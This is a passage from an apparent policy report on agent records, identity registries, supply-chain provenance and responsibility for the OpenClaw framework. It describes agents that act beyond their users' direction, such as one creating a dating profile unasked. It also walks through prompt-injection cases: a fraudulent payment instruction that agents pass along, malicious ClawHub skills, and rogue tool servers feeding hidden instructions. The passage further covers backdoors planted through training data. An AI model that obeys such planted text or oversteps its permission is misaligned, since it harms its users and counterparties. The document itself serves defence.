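Few readers should have access to the factory's log. The factory's security staff need the whole log, while a supplier needs at most the entries for its own dealings with the factory. An outside investigator should get the entries that concern the incident. The system should record every time somebody reads an entry.

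How long to keep records depends on how long incidents take to come to light. The TechRadar piece reports that an Anthropic model's false tip to Philadelphia police went unnoticed for 72 days, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, and Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach by Gemini. Deleting log entries after 30 days would have destroyed the evidence in all three cases. Keeping full text for six months creates a privacy risk, so a deployer could delete the text of routine messages sooner and keep the other fields and the hash.

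### A payment that went to the wrong account

Suppose a fraudster adds a sentence to a delivery note directing payments for the order to a new bank account. A freight company's agent reads the note and copies the sentence into its quote to the supplier's agent. The supplier's agent puts the new account number on its invoice. The factory's purchasing agent pays $4,800 into that account, and three weeks later the supplier asks for its money.

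| Question | All three companies have full records | The freight company has none | Nobody has records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the supplier's agent send the invoice? | Yes, its signature matches | Yes, its signature matches | The supplier can deny it |
| Where did the account number come from? | The delivery note | The freight company's quote | Unknown |
| Was the freight agent deceived? | Yes, it copied the note | Unknown | Nobody knows that it was involved |
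| Who else received the number? | Everyone listed in the freight company's log | The supplier, and anyone who comes forward | Unknown |

With full records, an investigator can trace the payment back to the invoice, then to the quote, then to the note. The freight company can warn its other customers the same day. The authority field shows a second fault. The supplier never gave its sales agent permission to change bank details, so its software should have refused the invoice. The records don't determine who bears the $4,800, but the three companies will be arguing about the same facts.

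Partial records trace the number only as far as the freight company. Its agent may have been deceived, or an employee may have planted the number, and the company cannot clear itself. An honest company therefore has a selfish reason to keep logs. Even if it had stored only hashes, it could show that the delivery note was the source once somebody produced a copy.

Without records of the exchange, the factory has only a bank statement and an invoice that the supplier disowns. The bank may be able to trace the money, but the sentence stays in the delivery note, and the next customer's agent may follow it too.

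### What exists in late 2026

Companies can already give their own agents identities. NIST says that OAuth 2.0, a standard for delegating access, and SPIFFE, which identifies running software, can serve many agents inside an enterprise. Much less is ready for identifying agents that belong to different owners.

| Component | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 and SPIFFE | Established standards that companies can use now |
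| Proof that whoever presents a token also holds its key (a standard called DPoP) | Available now |
| Signed A2A agent cards | Available since March 2026, optional |
| WIMSE, which extends identity for running software across several systems, and Transaction Tokens | Emerging specifications |
| Credentials that bind a consumer's agent to the consumer (FIDO, an industry standards body) | Early work |
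| NIST's guidelines on protecting tokens | Final since September 2026 |
| NIST's ten tenets for agent identity | Published in October 2026 as a starting point |
| NIST's practice guide with worked examples | Not yet published |
| Shared registry with disclosure only under due process | Proposal |

In February 2026, NIST's AI centre launched an initiative on standards for agents, with research on agent security and identity among its three priorities, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* reports. In the same month, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked what information an agent's identity should carry, whether that identity should be fixed or last only for one task, and how to issue and revoke keys. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026*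 (2026) summarises what companies told NIST in a parallel consultation on agent security. Okta, GoDaddy, Cloudflare and others wanted unique credentials, narrow permissions and revocation at machine speed, and respondents agreed that NIST's existing identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. Some of these companies sell identity services, so they have a commercial interest in these measures, but they may still be right.

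NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on tokens on 15 September. The ten tenets followed on 27 October in Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). As summarised in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they call for an identity for each agent that is distinct from its user's and traceable to whoever launched it. Access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and the agent's actions should go into a tamper-evident record that it cannot alter. NIST concedes that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. In November the page for NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project at NIST's cybersecurity centre that is to produce the practice guide, still gave its status as "Soliciting Comments". ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term that US federal agencies must now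 use for AI.)

The original project also left out the hardest case, outside agents from untrusted sources. *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary of the February paper by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes a demonstration for enterprise settings that does not aim to cover them. The scope has since widened to consumer uses, which the October tenets cover and for which NIST also plans demonstrations.

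Guidance on records is at a similar stage. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST and the US security agencies NSA and CISA, lists ten voluntary practices, including collecting and retaining evidence. It mainly addresses organisations that train or test highly capable agents, a focus the TechRadar piece criticises for leaving out the victims. NIST also plans to examine how logs should change to support AI investigations, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

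Outside NIST, proposals are more common than finished standards. One proposal, posted at the IETF, the body that standardises internet protocols, is an individual draft and so has no official standing. In PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), the intelligence official Doug Cossa says that US federal agencies do not yet have a unified system for establishing an agent's identity.

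### Privacy, and disclosure under due process

A registry that links every agent to its owner could become a record of what people buy, read and ask about. Chan and colleagues argue that an agent can be linked to an identity without making that identity public. A trusted intermediary could hold the name, or the agent's ID could reveal only that some real person is responsible.

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) turn this idea into a design, which came out of an August workshop hosted by the Center for AI Safety and Hadfield. An agent registers with a third party and receives a pairwise pseudonymous identifier. Like a licence plate, the identifier means little by itself, but the registry can trace it to a legal person. In existing identity standards, "pairwise" means that each counterparty sees a different identifier, so a filter supplier and a health insurer can't combine what they know about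 the same customer.

The agent also registers a profile with details such as its model, the tests it has undergone, its owner and the scope of its authority. A counterparty decides how much of this it needs. A shop selling a $12 filter may ignore identity or just confirm that an identifier exists. A bank asked to move a large sum may request proof of authority and the owner's name. A neutral third party can hold the sensitive details in escrow and release some or all of them only under due process of law, if the agent's actions caused harm.

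In the $4,800 fraud, for example, the supplier could take the freight agent's identifier and the signed quote to a court. If the evidence persuaded the judge, the registry would have to name the owner of that identifier. Everyone else in the registry would stay anonymous, as would the freight company's other dealings.

Hadfield and colleagues say their proposal needs no new legislation or government body. That seems right for the technology, since existing standards already support much of it, but doubtful for the promise of due process. A registry can commit by contract to refuse private requests without a court order, but it can't refuse a government with the legal power to demand the data. They also leave open whose courts would decide when the victim, the registry and the owner are in three different countries. Users would therefore have to trust the law of the country where the registry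 keeps its records.

Privacy also conflicts with fast revocation. If the supplier checks with the registry before every order that an ID is still valid, the registry's operator learns who trades with whom and when. A credential that the supplier can verify without contacting the registry avoids this, but a revoked agent can then continue until the credential expires. Fifteen minutes of exposure may be acceptable for orders of filters, but for large bank transfers an immediate check is probably worth the loss of privacy.

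### Anonymity, cost and copies

Escrow doesn't help people who need to stay anonymous even from a court, such as a dissident in a country whose judges follow the government's orders. Their only protection is that many activities require no ID. Hadfield and colleagues compare this to opening a bank account, which requires identification, and paying in cash, which doesn't. Asking for ID takes a service little effort and may reduce fraud, so if every service makes its own choice, anonymous agents could lose access to most of the internet without anyone deciding that they should. A rule on what services may demand would prevent this more reliably than a voluntary design can. People without agents would also be affected, because services may ask them to prove that they are human.

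A hobbyist who runs one OpenClaw agent can't afford the identity checks that a bank pays for. Cheaper forms of identification exist, but they prove less. GoDaddy has proposed a naming service that ties an agent to an internet domain, which almost anyone can afford. It shows that the same party controls the agent and the domain. Others can then recognise the agent when it returns, but they may not learn who owns it. Small developers could use this for low-risk work and pay for a full check only when their agents need to handle other people's money.

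Software is also easy to copy. If someone clones an agent along with its private key, both copies pass every check, and the registry lists one agent where there are two. Keeping the key in a hardware chip that won't release it stops a clone on another machine from signing. Legitimate copies need their own identifiers and a record of which agent they came from. Hadfield and colleagues want a system that can handle agents that exist for 20 milliseconds as well as 20 years. A central registry could hardly process every instance of every company's agents at 10,000 runs a day. It would be more practical to register only the factory that creates them and let it issue short-lived IDs. Outsiders could then always find the factory, but they would depend on its records to learn which instance had acted.

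### Agents that never register

Criminals won't register agents under their own names, and Hadfield and colleagues also consider agents that have no owner and run on poorly monitored computers. Registration can still limit such agents, because a bank or a cloud provider can refuse an agent without an ID. This works only if the service can tell that it is dealing with an agent. NIST acknowledges that companies may struggle to do so when consumers share their passwords, and concludes that the secure option also has to be the easy one.

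An ID check does nothing against agents that break in rather than ask for service as customers, like those that attacked Hugging Face. Investigators traced those agents to OpenAI only after the attack, and Hadfield and colleagues expect future attacks to be harder to attribute. A company in Hugging Face's position has to rely mainly on its own system logs, which it can keep whether or not anyone else adopts agent IDs.

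## Checking where an agent's updates come from

An agent ID can identify the code and model an agent runs, but someone still has to check where they came from. The factory needs this check whenever one of its agents installs an update. Suppose its purchasing agent uses a skill that compares filter prices, and the skill's author releases version 2.4. If someone has slipped malicious code into that version, the code may be able to do anything the agent has permission to do.

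Version 2.4 starts as source code, which a build service turns into a file that users can download. The file gets a signature and an entry in a public log, and a registry offers it to agents. The factory can check the file at installation, and the registry may revoke it later. Each stage can leave evidence of origin, but that evidence proves less than people tend to assume. Several times in 2026, attackers released malware with genuine evidence of origin.

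### Source code and the build

The author submits the new code to a repository, which also keeps every earlier version. The repository can record who submitted the change and whether a second person reviewed it. Version 1.2 of SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an open framework for such evidence, restored a set of levels for source code. SLSA describes level 2 as focusing on history and provenance, and level 3 as focusing on the continuous enforcement of technical controls. The record can show that a review took place, but the reviewer may have missed a malicious line.

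An attacker who interferes with the build can leave the source code untouched, so people who read the source will find nothing wrong. SLSA's *Build* sets out four levels of protection for this stage.

| Level | Requirement | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing |
| 1 | A record of the build, possibly incomplete and unsigned | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong version |
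| 2 | A hosted build service that generates and signs the record | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | A hosted service that also keeps builds from influencing one another and keeps signing secrets out of their reach | Tampering during the build |

A level 2 record ties version 2.4 to the author's repository and to a known build service. According to SLSA, forging this record takes a deliberate attack, though possibly an easy one. To forge a level 3 record, an attacker has to exploit a weakness in the build service, which SLSA describes as beyond most adversaries.

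The levels don't cover the author's intentions, so a program written by a criminal can still have a level 3 record proving that the build service built it faithfully.

### The signature and the public log

An author who signs releases with a long-lived key has to guard it for years, and a thief who copies it can sign anything in the author's name. Sigstore, a free signing service that many open-source projects use, avoids this by giving each release its own key:

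1. The build service creates a pair of keys and obtains a token that names the repository and the build script.
2. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to that name for about ten minutes.
3. The build service signs the file and throws the private key away.
4. Sigstore enters the signature in a public log, which anyone can read and in which a later alteration would be visible.

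Before installing version 2.4, the factory's software checks that the signature matches the file, that the certificate names the author's repository, and that the log entry dates from the ten minutes when the certificate was valid.

The factory has to decide in advance which name it expects on the signature. If it accepts any valid signature, an attacker can sign a fake price-comparison skill from his own account and pass the check. The log lets the author discover a release that nobody on the project made, but only if somebody watches it, and it can't prevent such a release.

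### The registry and the check at installation

The signatures on old versions remain valid. An attacker who controls the registry's server, or the connection to it, could therefore send version 2.1, which has a known flaw, to the factory, and the signature check would still pass. The attacker could also keep sending the factory last month's catalogue to hide any later fix.

The Update Framework (TUF), a design for software updates, deals with both tricks by splitting the registry's authority into four roles with separate keys. The *root* role specifies which keys belong to the others. The *targets* role lists the available files with their hashes, and it can delegate part of the list so that only the author's key can sign for the author's skill. The *snapshot* role records which lists belong together. The *timestamp* role signs a short, quickly expiring statement of which snapshot is newest.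 The factory's software stores the latest version numbers it has seen and rejects anything older. It treats an expired timestamp as a sign that somebody may be withholding updates.

A registry can also require several people to sign for a role, for example three of five for the root, so that an attacker can't sign for it with a single stolen key. But TUF only proves that a file is the one the registry currently means to offer, so it will still deliver a malicious skill that the registry has accepted.

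The simplest check at installation, called pinning, needs no cooperation from the author. The factory examines a version once, records its hash, and refuses any other file until somebody approves it. Pinning doesn't identify who made the file, but the factory will notice if anyone changes it afterwards.

A skill usually contains packages by other people, which contain further packages. A software bill of materials lists all of these with their versions. The two common formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can also describe models and datasets, so a deployer can keep one inventory for the whole agent. If a package turns out to be malicious, the factory can use the inventory to find out which of its 40 agents contain it, though the inventory doesn't block anything itself. The entries about a model depend on what its developer discloses, so the training data field stays empty if the developer doesn't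 say what the data were.

### Sixty components and one missing signature

Suppose an agent has 60 components and each has a 90% chance of carrying a signature, independently of the others. The chance that all of them do is

0.9⁶⁰ ≈ 0.0018,

or about 0.2%. A deployer who refused to run any agent with an unsigned part would have to switch off 998 agents out of every 1,000. To get 90% of agents through such a rule, the signing rate per component would have to reach about 99.8%.

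Assuming independence probably makes the problem look worse than it is. A company that signs one of its packages tends to sign them all, so unsigned components cluster in certain agents and more of the other agents are fully signed. In the extreme case, where each agent's components are either all signed or all unsigned, 90% of agents would be fully signed. The true figure lies between that and the estimate based on independence, but a buyer can't tell where from a statement that "90% of components are signed".

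On average, six of the 60 components lack a signature, and the risk depends heavily on which six. The factory could accept an unsigned package that formats dates, provided it pins the package, and require full provenance for anything that handles payments or passwords. Even the date package would need a narrow sandbox, because any code that runs with the agent's full permissions can read the payment credentials.

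### Model weights

A large model may consist of dozens of files. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models. The tool calculates a hash of every file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest, by default through Sigstore. If somebody swaps or removes a file, verification fails. This lets a deployer who downloads a well-known model from a public site check that it is not an altered copy uploaded by a stranger.

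The signature doesn't show what the model learned in training. Somebody who plants text in the training data may teach the model to behave differently when its input contains a certain phrase, and the developer would then sign the model without knowing about it. A buyer can check ordinary code by reading the source, but learns almost nothing from looking at a model's billions of weights. Repeating the training takes data and computing power that outsiders rarely have, and even an exact repeat would reproduce the hidden behaviour, because the planted text would still be in the data.

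A signed record of training that includes the hash of each dataset would let deployers find the models trained on a dataset that later turned out to be poisoned. Until then, they have to rely on testing, which can easily miss a rare trigger phrase, and on narrow permissions, which work whatever the cause of the bad behaviour.

Deployers whose model runs on the developer's servers have no file to verify. They can ask for a fixed version and advance notice of changes, but they have to take the developer's word that the version stayed fixed.

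### Changes that involve no release

Signing tools work on files published at a specific time. The table shows how they apply to the parts of an agent that can change.

| Part | Evidence that tools can provide | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Framework code | Build record, signature, TUF, bill of materials | Flaws and malice already in the source |
| Skills | The same, where the registry supports it | Instructions and data that the skill fetches after installation |
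| Model weights | Model signature, AI bill of materials | Behaviour learned from planted data, models on the developer's servers |
| Tool descriptions | Comparison with the hash of an approved list | A server that behaves differently behind the same description |
| Standing instructions | Signed and reviewed file under the deployer's control | Text that the agent fetches from somebody else's server |
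| Memory | A log of where each entry came from | Whether the entry is true |

Valid signatures from a level 3 build on every file would not have stopped a skill called money-radar from biasing an agent's advice. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found the skill on ClawHub, the registry for OpenClaw skills. It was presented as an adviser on banks and brokers. Each time it ran, it fetched a list of about 60 financial products from the publisher's server and instructed the agent to recommend them through links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the recommendations at any time without changing the skill.

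A deployer can prevent this by allowing each skill to contact only a short list of addresses, or by requiring that its data come in reviewed releases. Skills that report current prices can't wait for reviewed releases, so the deployer must treat their output with the same suspicion as any other text from outside.

Settings files are another weak spot. In February 2026, a group of 19 malicious packages posed as popular programming tools, including Claude Code and OpenClaw. According to Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (2026), the packages added a rogue tool server to the settings of AI coding assistants. Through that server, attackers could feed the assistants hidden instructions. The assistants' own code was unchanged, so checking its signature would not have revealed the attack. Deployers should therefore pin the settings as well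 as the software.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

When ClawHub became popular in early 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least one week old could publish a skill (The Hacker News, 2026). Koi (2026), a security company, audited all 2,857 skills on the site and found that 341 (12%) were malicious. It attributed 335 of those to a single campaign. By 16 February it had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700, or about 8%. Nobody knows how many agents installed the malicious skills.

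Most of the skills looked professional and contained little or no malicious code. They included instructions for the user or the agent to first install a "prerequisite" from another site, and that program stole passwords and cryptocurrency keys.

Signatures would hardly have helped, because the attackers didn't impersonate anyone. Antiy's *ClawHavoc* describes how they registered as ordinary developers and uploaded skills in bulk. Their signatures would have been valid, but would have named accounts the user didn't recognize. A limit on new publishers would have helped more. The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system* reports that a single account published over 300 malicious skills. If ClawHub had limited each new account to five skills until somebody had reviewed them, the attacker would have needed more than 60 accounts to publish as many. On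 the user's side, a sandbox that refuses to run newly downloaded programs would have stopped the theft even after the agent had followed the malicious instructions.

In response, ClawHub has used the malware service VirusTotal since February to scan every new skill and rescan existing ones daily. It blocks skills that the scans identify as malicious and puts a warning on suspicious ones. This presumably removed a lot of crude malware, but between February and May Unit 42 still found five harmful skills that ClawHub hadn't blocked. Two of them, aimed at traders, used the same fake prerequisite as the first campaign, yet one passed the automated audit and the other received no verdict.

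Another of the five had an instruction file so large that scanners tended to skip it. The security company JFrog had disclosed this skill in March, and users could still download it in mid-May. Detection had worked in that case, and the failure lay in revocation. A registry that publishes how long it takes to remove a skill after a credible report would tell deployers more than one that merely says it scans everything. (Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such skills, including Koi's product, so it has an interest in showing that the registry's own checks fall short. The five examples are specific enough to take seriously anyway, and OpenClaw deleted all of them after the report.)

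Attackers also moved to places that the scans didn't cover. Help Net Security's *Fake troubleshooting tip on ClawHub leads to infostealer infection* (2026) describes malicious comments under popular, legitimate skills, which the scanner missed because it read only the skills. Other attackers cloned existing skills and added malicious code later, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, which reports 1.7 million downloads for one family of clones. Provenance would have shown users who knew the original author that a clone came from someone else, and pinning would have held back the later code until someone had looked at it.

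### The npm worm of September 2025

npm is the largest registry of packages in JavaScript, a language in which programmers write much of the web and many agent tools. In September 2025 a piece of malware known as Shai-Hulud began to spread through it. Once a developer had installed an infected package, the malware searched the machine for passwords and access keys. If it found the developer's key to npm, it logged in as that developer, added itself to the developer's other packages and published them as new versions. The next people to update were then infected in turn.

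Krebs on Security (2025) counted at least 187 infected packages on 16 September and reported that the worm had briefly infected several packages from the security company CrowdStrike. A week later, the US cybersecurity agency CISA put the number above 500 in *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025). The worm spread the way a harmful instruction passes between agents, except that it moved through shared packages and used stolen keys instead of persuasion.

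Provenance checks could have stopped this version of the attack. The worm used stolen keys to upload packages that didn't come from the projects' official build services, so an installer that required a build record from the expected repository would have refused them. The protection would have been temporary, though, because the worm also stole keys to GitHub, where most of these projects keep their source code. An attacker with such a key can try to change the source so that the official build service produces a malicious package with a valid build record.

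A second factor at login, such as a hardware key, would also have made a stolen npm key much less useful. npm has since tightened its rules. According to TAG Security's *Shai-Hulud Self-Replicating Worm*, one change is that developers who publish from their own machines must use two-factor authentication.

### Malicious releases with genuine papers

On 1 June 2026, attackers released malicious versions of at least 32 npm packages from the software company Red Hat. The packages had about 80,000 downloads a week. According to Unit 42, the attackers had taken over an employee's GitHub account and used it to add code that nobody reviewed. They then started Red Hat's own release process, so the packages carried valid SLSA provenance that correctly identified Red Hat's pipeline as the builder.

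BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* explains how the attackers got around the review. A repository can hold several parallel versions of the code, called branches, and Red Hat had protected the main one. The attackers created temporary branches, added a counterfeit release script to them and published from there. npm accepted the result because it trusted the whole repository.

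Red Hat could probably have stopped this with a narrower rule that allowed releases only from the protected branch. Users could have applied the same rule, because the build record names the branch, but hardly anyone checks that field. Better protection for the employee's account might also have helped, depending on how the attackers got in.

The attack on TanStack, a popular set of tools for building websites, shows the limits of that remedy. The attacker did not need an employee's account. According to SLSA (2026), the attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code, as any outsider may, and an unsafe setting ran the attacker's code with the project's own privileges. That code planted material in a temporary store that the official release process later reused. The malicious code then ran inside that process, took the token that proves the project's identity, and published directly to npm.

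InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that the attack produced 84 malicious versions of 42 packages within six minutes on 11 May 2026. The malware went on to infect more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. This time the build records listed the correct repository and release script, and the main branch.

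The SLSA project disputes some news reports that the malicious packages had met its level 3. npm's built-in provenance reaches level 2, and a level 3 service must prevent one build from contaminating another and keep builds from accessing the signing identity. The project has an interest in defending its framework, but it seems right here, because its requirements explicitly cover this type of contamination. It also concedes that checking the finished provenance record could not have protected users, since the record was accurate.

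Two other measures might have worked. The first is an alert when a release run publishes packages but ends with the status "failed". Both runs that published malware ended this way because a test caught a problem after the packages had gone out, and an alert could have shortened the exposure by hours. The second is an independent rebuild, in which a second party builds the package from the same source on its own machines. Its copy wouldn't contain the planted material, and where a build gives exactly the same file every time, a mismatch between the two copies would also reveal the tampering.

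The same pattern returned in August with a worm called ChainDrop. It began with keyv, a small storage package that 1,703 other packages use. The first malicious version also had a correct SLSA record, according to OpenNET's *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов*. OpenNET counts 2,212 malicious versions of 444 packages, while the security company Aikido found more than 1,300 affected packages, according to TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*. Headlines such as Muncaster's (2026) *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* can make the damage seem larger than it probably was, because the two billion figure counts normal installs of the packages, not installs of the malicious versions. Three packages, each downloaded around 150 million times a week, account for nearly all of that figure, and their similar totals suggest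 that one installation is often counted three times.

The table compares what each check would probably have done against each attack. The entries are judgements based on how the attacks worked, since nobody can rerun them.

| Check | ClawHub, early 2026 | npm worm, 2025 | Red Hat | TanStack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid signature from any publisher | No | No | No | No |
| Build record from the expected repository | No | Yes, until attackers adapted | No | No |
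| Releases only from the protected branch | No | Yes, until attackers adapted | Yes | No |
| Level 3 isolation of the build | No | Only if users insisted on it | No | Yes |
| Limits on new publishers | Yes, in large part | No | No | No |
| Narrow permissions for the installed software | Less harm | Less harm | Less harm | Less harm |

Provenance has still made attacks harder. In 2025 an attacker needed only a stolen upload key, but attacking a user who checks provenance now requires taking over a repository or a build process. The records also help investigators after an attack, because they show which process produced the bad version and therefore where to look. But deployers are mistaken if they treat valid provenance as sufficient reason to install an update.

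### Revocation and waiting periods

Suppose a malicious version of the factory's skill appears at midnight. Somebody discovers it after 6 hours, and the registry revokes it at once. The factory's agents install updates immediately and check for revocations every 24 hours. An agent that made its last check just before 6 a.m. won't learn of the problem until just before 6 a.m. the next day, so the exposure can last

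6 + 24 = 30 hours.

At 10,000 runs a day, a 30-hour exposure covers 12,500 runs. Hourly checks cut the longest exposure to 7 hours, or about 2,900 runs. More frequent checks can't bring it below the 6 hours that discovery took.

If the factory waits until a version is at least 72 hours old and checks for a revocation just before installing it, its agents never run this version. But the same rule delays every urgent fix by 72 hours. If version 2.4 closes a security hole that criminals already use, the factory's agents will run another 30,000 times with the hole open.

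Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how often each case occurs. Avoiding a malicious version prevents up to 30 hours of exposure, while delaying an urgent fix adds 72. If every hour of exposure were equally harmful, waiting would make sense only when malicious versions were at least 2.4 times as common as urgent fixes. But a malicious version may steal passwords within seconds, while an unpatched vulnerability does harm only if somebody finds and uses it, so waiting can make sense at a much lower ratio.

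Most deployers should wait by default and have a named person approve exceptions. That person should confirm the fix through a second source, such as a notice from the registry, because attackers can also label their versions urgent.

Waiting works against attacks that are large enough to be noticed quickly. TechRadar's *Mini Shai-Halud hackers publish over 600 compromised npm packages* describes one such attack on 19 May 2026, when attackers published 639 malicious versions of 323 packages within one hour. Less conspicuous attacks can go unnoticed for longer than any reasonable delay. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes a campaign that started in August 2023 and used only eight packages. The February malware that tampered with AI assistants held back its second stage for 48 to 96 hours on ordinary computers, so a deployer who tested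 it for two days would have missed part of its behaviour. And if every deployer waits, nobody will discover an attack by being harmed by it, so somebody has to examine new versions during those 72 hours.

Revocation also has to reach the agents. When a registry deletes a skill, the copies that agents have already installed keep running unless their software checks a list and stops them. An attacker might block access to that list, so TUF's expiring timestamps are useful here. An agent that can't obtain a fresh timestamp should stop using the skill for payments, even if it has received no warning. Sigstore's keys last only minutes, so instead of revoking a key, the deployer has to withdraw trust from a particular version or from the publisher's identity.

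Stopping the bad version doesn't undo what it did. Unit 42 describes early ClawHub skills that set up scheduled tasks, which kept contacting the attackers after the user had removed the skill. CISA told organisations to replace all developer credentials after the npm worm. The TanStack attack hit the software company Grafana Labs on 11 May. Grafana Labs gave outside investigators access to its logs, but they started work only on 1 June. For an agent, the clean-up has to include its memory and settings, which will be far easier if the factory has kept a copy of them from before the update.

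### Who does the work and who holds the power

By late 2026 many projects produce provenance, but the people installing their software seem to do much less checking. npm makes build records optional for authors, so an installer that rejected every package without one would break a great deal of software. ClawHub relies mainly on scanning, and added NVIDIA's analysis tool in June. Unit 42 still advises organisations to verify publishers themselves and audit skills line by line, which few small deployers could do. SLSA likewise acknowledges that few organisations can check every record for every package they depend on. It suggests that a trusted verifier check the records once and publish a signed summary. That would make checking practical, though a mistake by the verifier would affect everyone who relied on it.

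Authors can sign through Sigstore for free, and the signing can run automatically once somebody has set it up. Securing a release process is harder. After the attack, TanStack removed the unsafe setting, pinned every outside script it used to an exact version, required phishing-resistant login methods and added automatic scans of its release scripts. A company can give this work to an employee, but a volunteer who maintains a small package may have to do it unpaid, mostly for the benefit of companies that never contributed.

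It makes more sense to put the effort where it protects the most projects. SLSA says that level 3 usually requires significant changes to existing build platforms, which a few large companies run. If GitHub isolated all builds by default, thousands of volunteers would be protected without having to learn about contaminated build stores. Registries could similarly refuse releases from unprotected branches unless an author explicitly allowed them.

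This would also give more power to companies that already have a lot of it. In the TanStack case, GitHub, which Microsoft owns, stored the source, ran the build and issued the identity token. GitHub also owns npm, which distributed the packages. According to SLSA, GitHub's current route to level 3 moves trust from each developer to whoever controls a shared release script. If installers everywhere required signatures from a few recognised services, a developer whom those services refused, by mistake or on a government's order, could no longer publish anything that people would install. An outage at those services could also delay urgent fixes.

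The public log limits secret abuse, since a false certificate would leave a trace, but it offers no protection against an open refusal to sign. Deployers can keep some independence by accepting more than one signing service, accepting conventional keys from authors they know, and pinning versions they have examined themselves. Signing by hand through Sigstore also leaves the author's email address in the log permanently, which may deter people with good reason to use a pseudonym.

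## Deciding who answers for an open-source agent framework

GitHub can impose a security rule on everyone who publishes through it, because it runs the service. Nobody runs OpenClaw as a central service. Its developers publish the code, and anyone who downloads it has a complete copy that works without them.

Regulators normally control a product through the company that sells it, which they can inspect, fine or order to issue a recall. An open framework isn't sold, so there may be no company to hold responsible and no list of customers to warn. Its code comes from many contributors, few of whom control more than the lines they wrote. Users can keep running a copy after the project has withdrawn it. Because the agent runs on the user's own machine, the developers usually can't see what it does or stop it.

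Responsibility for what an agent does is therefore spread across several parties. In early 2026 a computer science student told his OpenClaw agent to explore its abilities and connect to agent platforms. He later found that it had created a profile for him on MoltMatch, an experimental dating site, and was screening matches without his explicit direction. The student had given the agent broad permission, OpenClaw's developers had designed it to act on such permission, the model had picked the dating site, and MoltMatch had accepted a profile that no person had filled in. It isn't obvious which of the four should have prevented this, though any of them could have.

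### From a hobby project to a foundation

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released OpenClaw on 24 November 2025 under the name Warelay. It connects a language model to messaging apps such as Signal and Telegram, so users can give an agent instructions by message. By January 2026 it was called Clawdbot, a play on Anthropic's model Claude. After Anthropic complained about its trademark, Steinberger renamed the project Moltbot on 27 January. He changed the name to OpenClaw three days later because he had never liked "Moltbot". By 2 March the project had 247,000 stars on GitHub, which work like bookmarks, and 47,700 forks, which are copies that other people can develop separately. Neither figure measures how many people use the software, and many forks probably never diverge from the original.

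According to De Mooy, Anthropic's lawyers gave Steinberger days to change the name and refused to let the old web addresses redirect to the new ones. She concludes that the project was "renamed, not contained". The new name didn't make the software safer, but a trademark complaint is a poor test of what a model provider can do, because Anthropic could also refuse to serve its model to OpenClaw agents.

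Steinberger announced on 14 February that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit, the OpenClaw Foundation, would look after the project. De Mooy overstates this by calling it OpenAI's acquisition of OpenClaw. The code's MIT licence lets anyone use, change and sell it, so OpenAI could not have taken existing copies away from anyone. OpenAI may still gain influence, since it now employs the project's best-known developer. The licence also disclaims the developers' liability. Steinberger and the foundation continue to develop OpenClaw, and the foundation released version 2.0 on 30 August.

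### The parties a rule could bind

A rule could apply to any of six parties, which differ in what they control and in what others can do if they don't cooperate.

| Party | What it can change | What happens if it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainers | Default settings, which contributions get in, how fast fixes come out | Others can publish a safer fork, but most users will probably stay with the original |
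| Foundation | Release rules, who may approve changes, use of the name | A regulator has a legal body to address, though developers could leave and continue under another name |
| Code host | Login rules, isolation of builds, removal of the project | A regulator can fine a large company, but even a removal leaves existing copies working |
| Registry | Which skills it accepts, how fast it removes a bad one | Deployers can block it or use another registry |
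| Model provider | Which requests its model answers, whether an account stays open | Safety depends on limits in the framework and on the agent's permissions |
| Deployer | Permissions, sandbox, spending, whether the agent runs at all | Others can only refuse to deal with the agent, or claim compensation afterwards |

The model provider can stop an agent remotely faster than anyone else can, but only if the agent uses its servers. If the provider closes an account, the agent gets no answer to its next request. The owner can then move to another provider, and Chinese developers have already adapted OpenClaw to DeepSeek's models. An owner who runs an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download) on their own machine doesn't depend on a provider. A duty on providers would therefore work well against careless users, but determined ones could get around it.

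Deployers have the most complete control. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes that they show this with a stand-down drill. The deployer tells its agents to stop while they are working as a team, then checks that they can no longer reach any system and that nothing is still running. An agent's reply that it has stopped doesn't count, because the harness may keep carrying out actions. A deployer that can't pass the drill would have to keep its agents away from its systems.

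It is reasonable to ask an electricity company to run drills, but a student with one agent on a laptop won't run them. His safety depends mostly on the software's default behavior, which the maintainers decide.

### Defaults, reviews and disclosure

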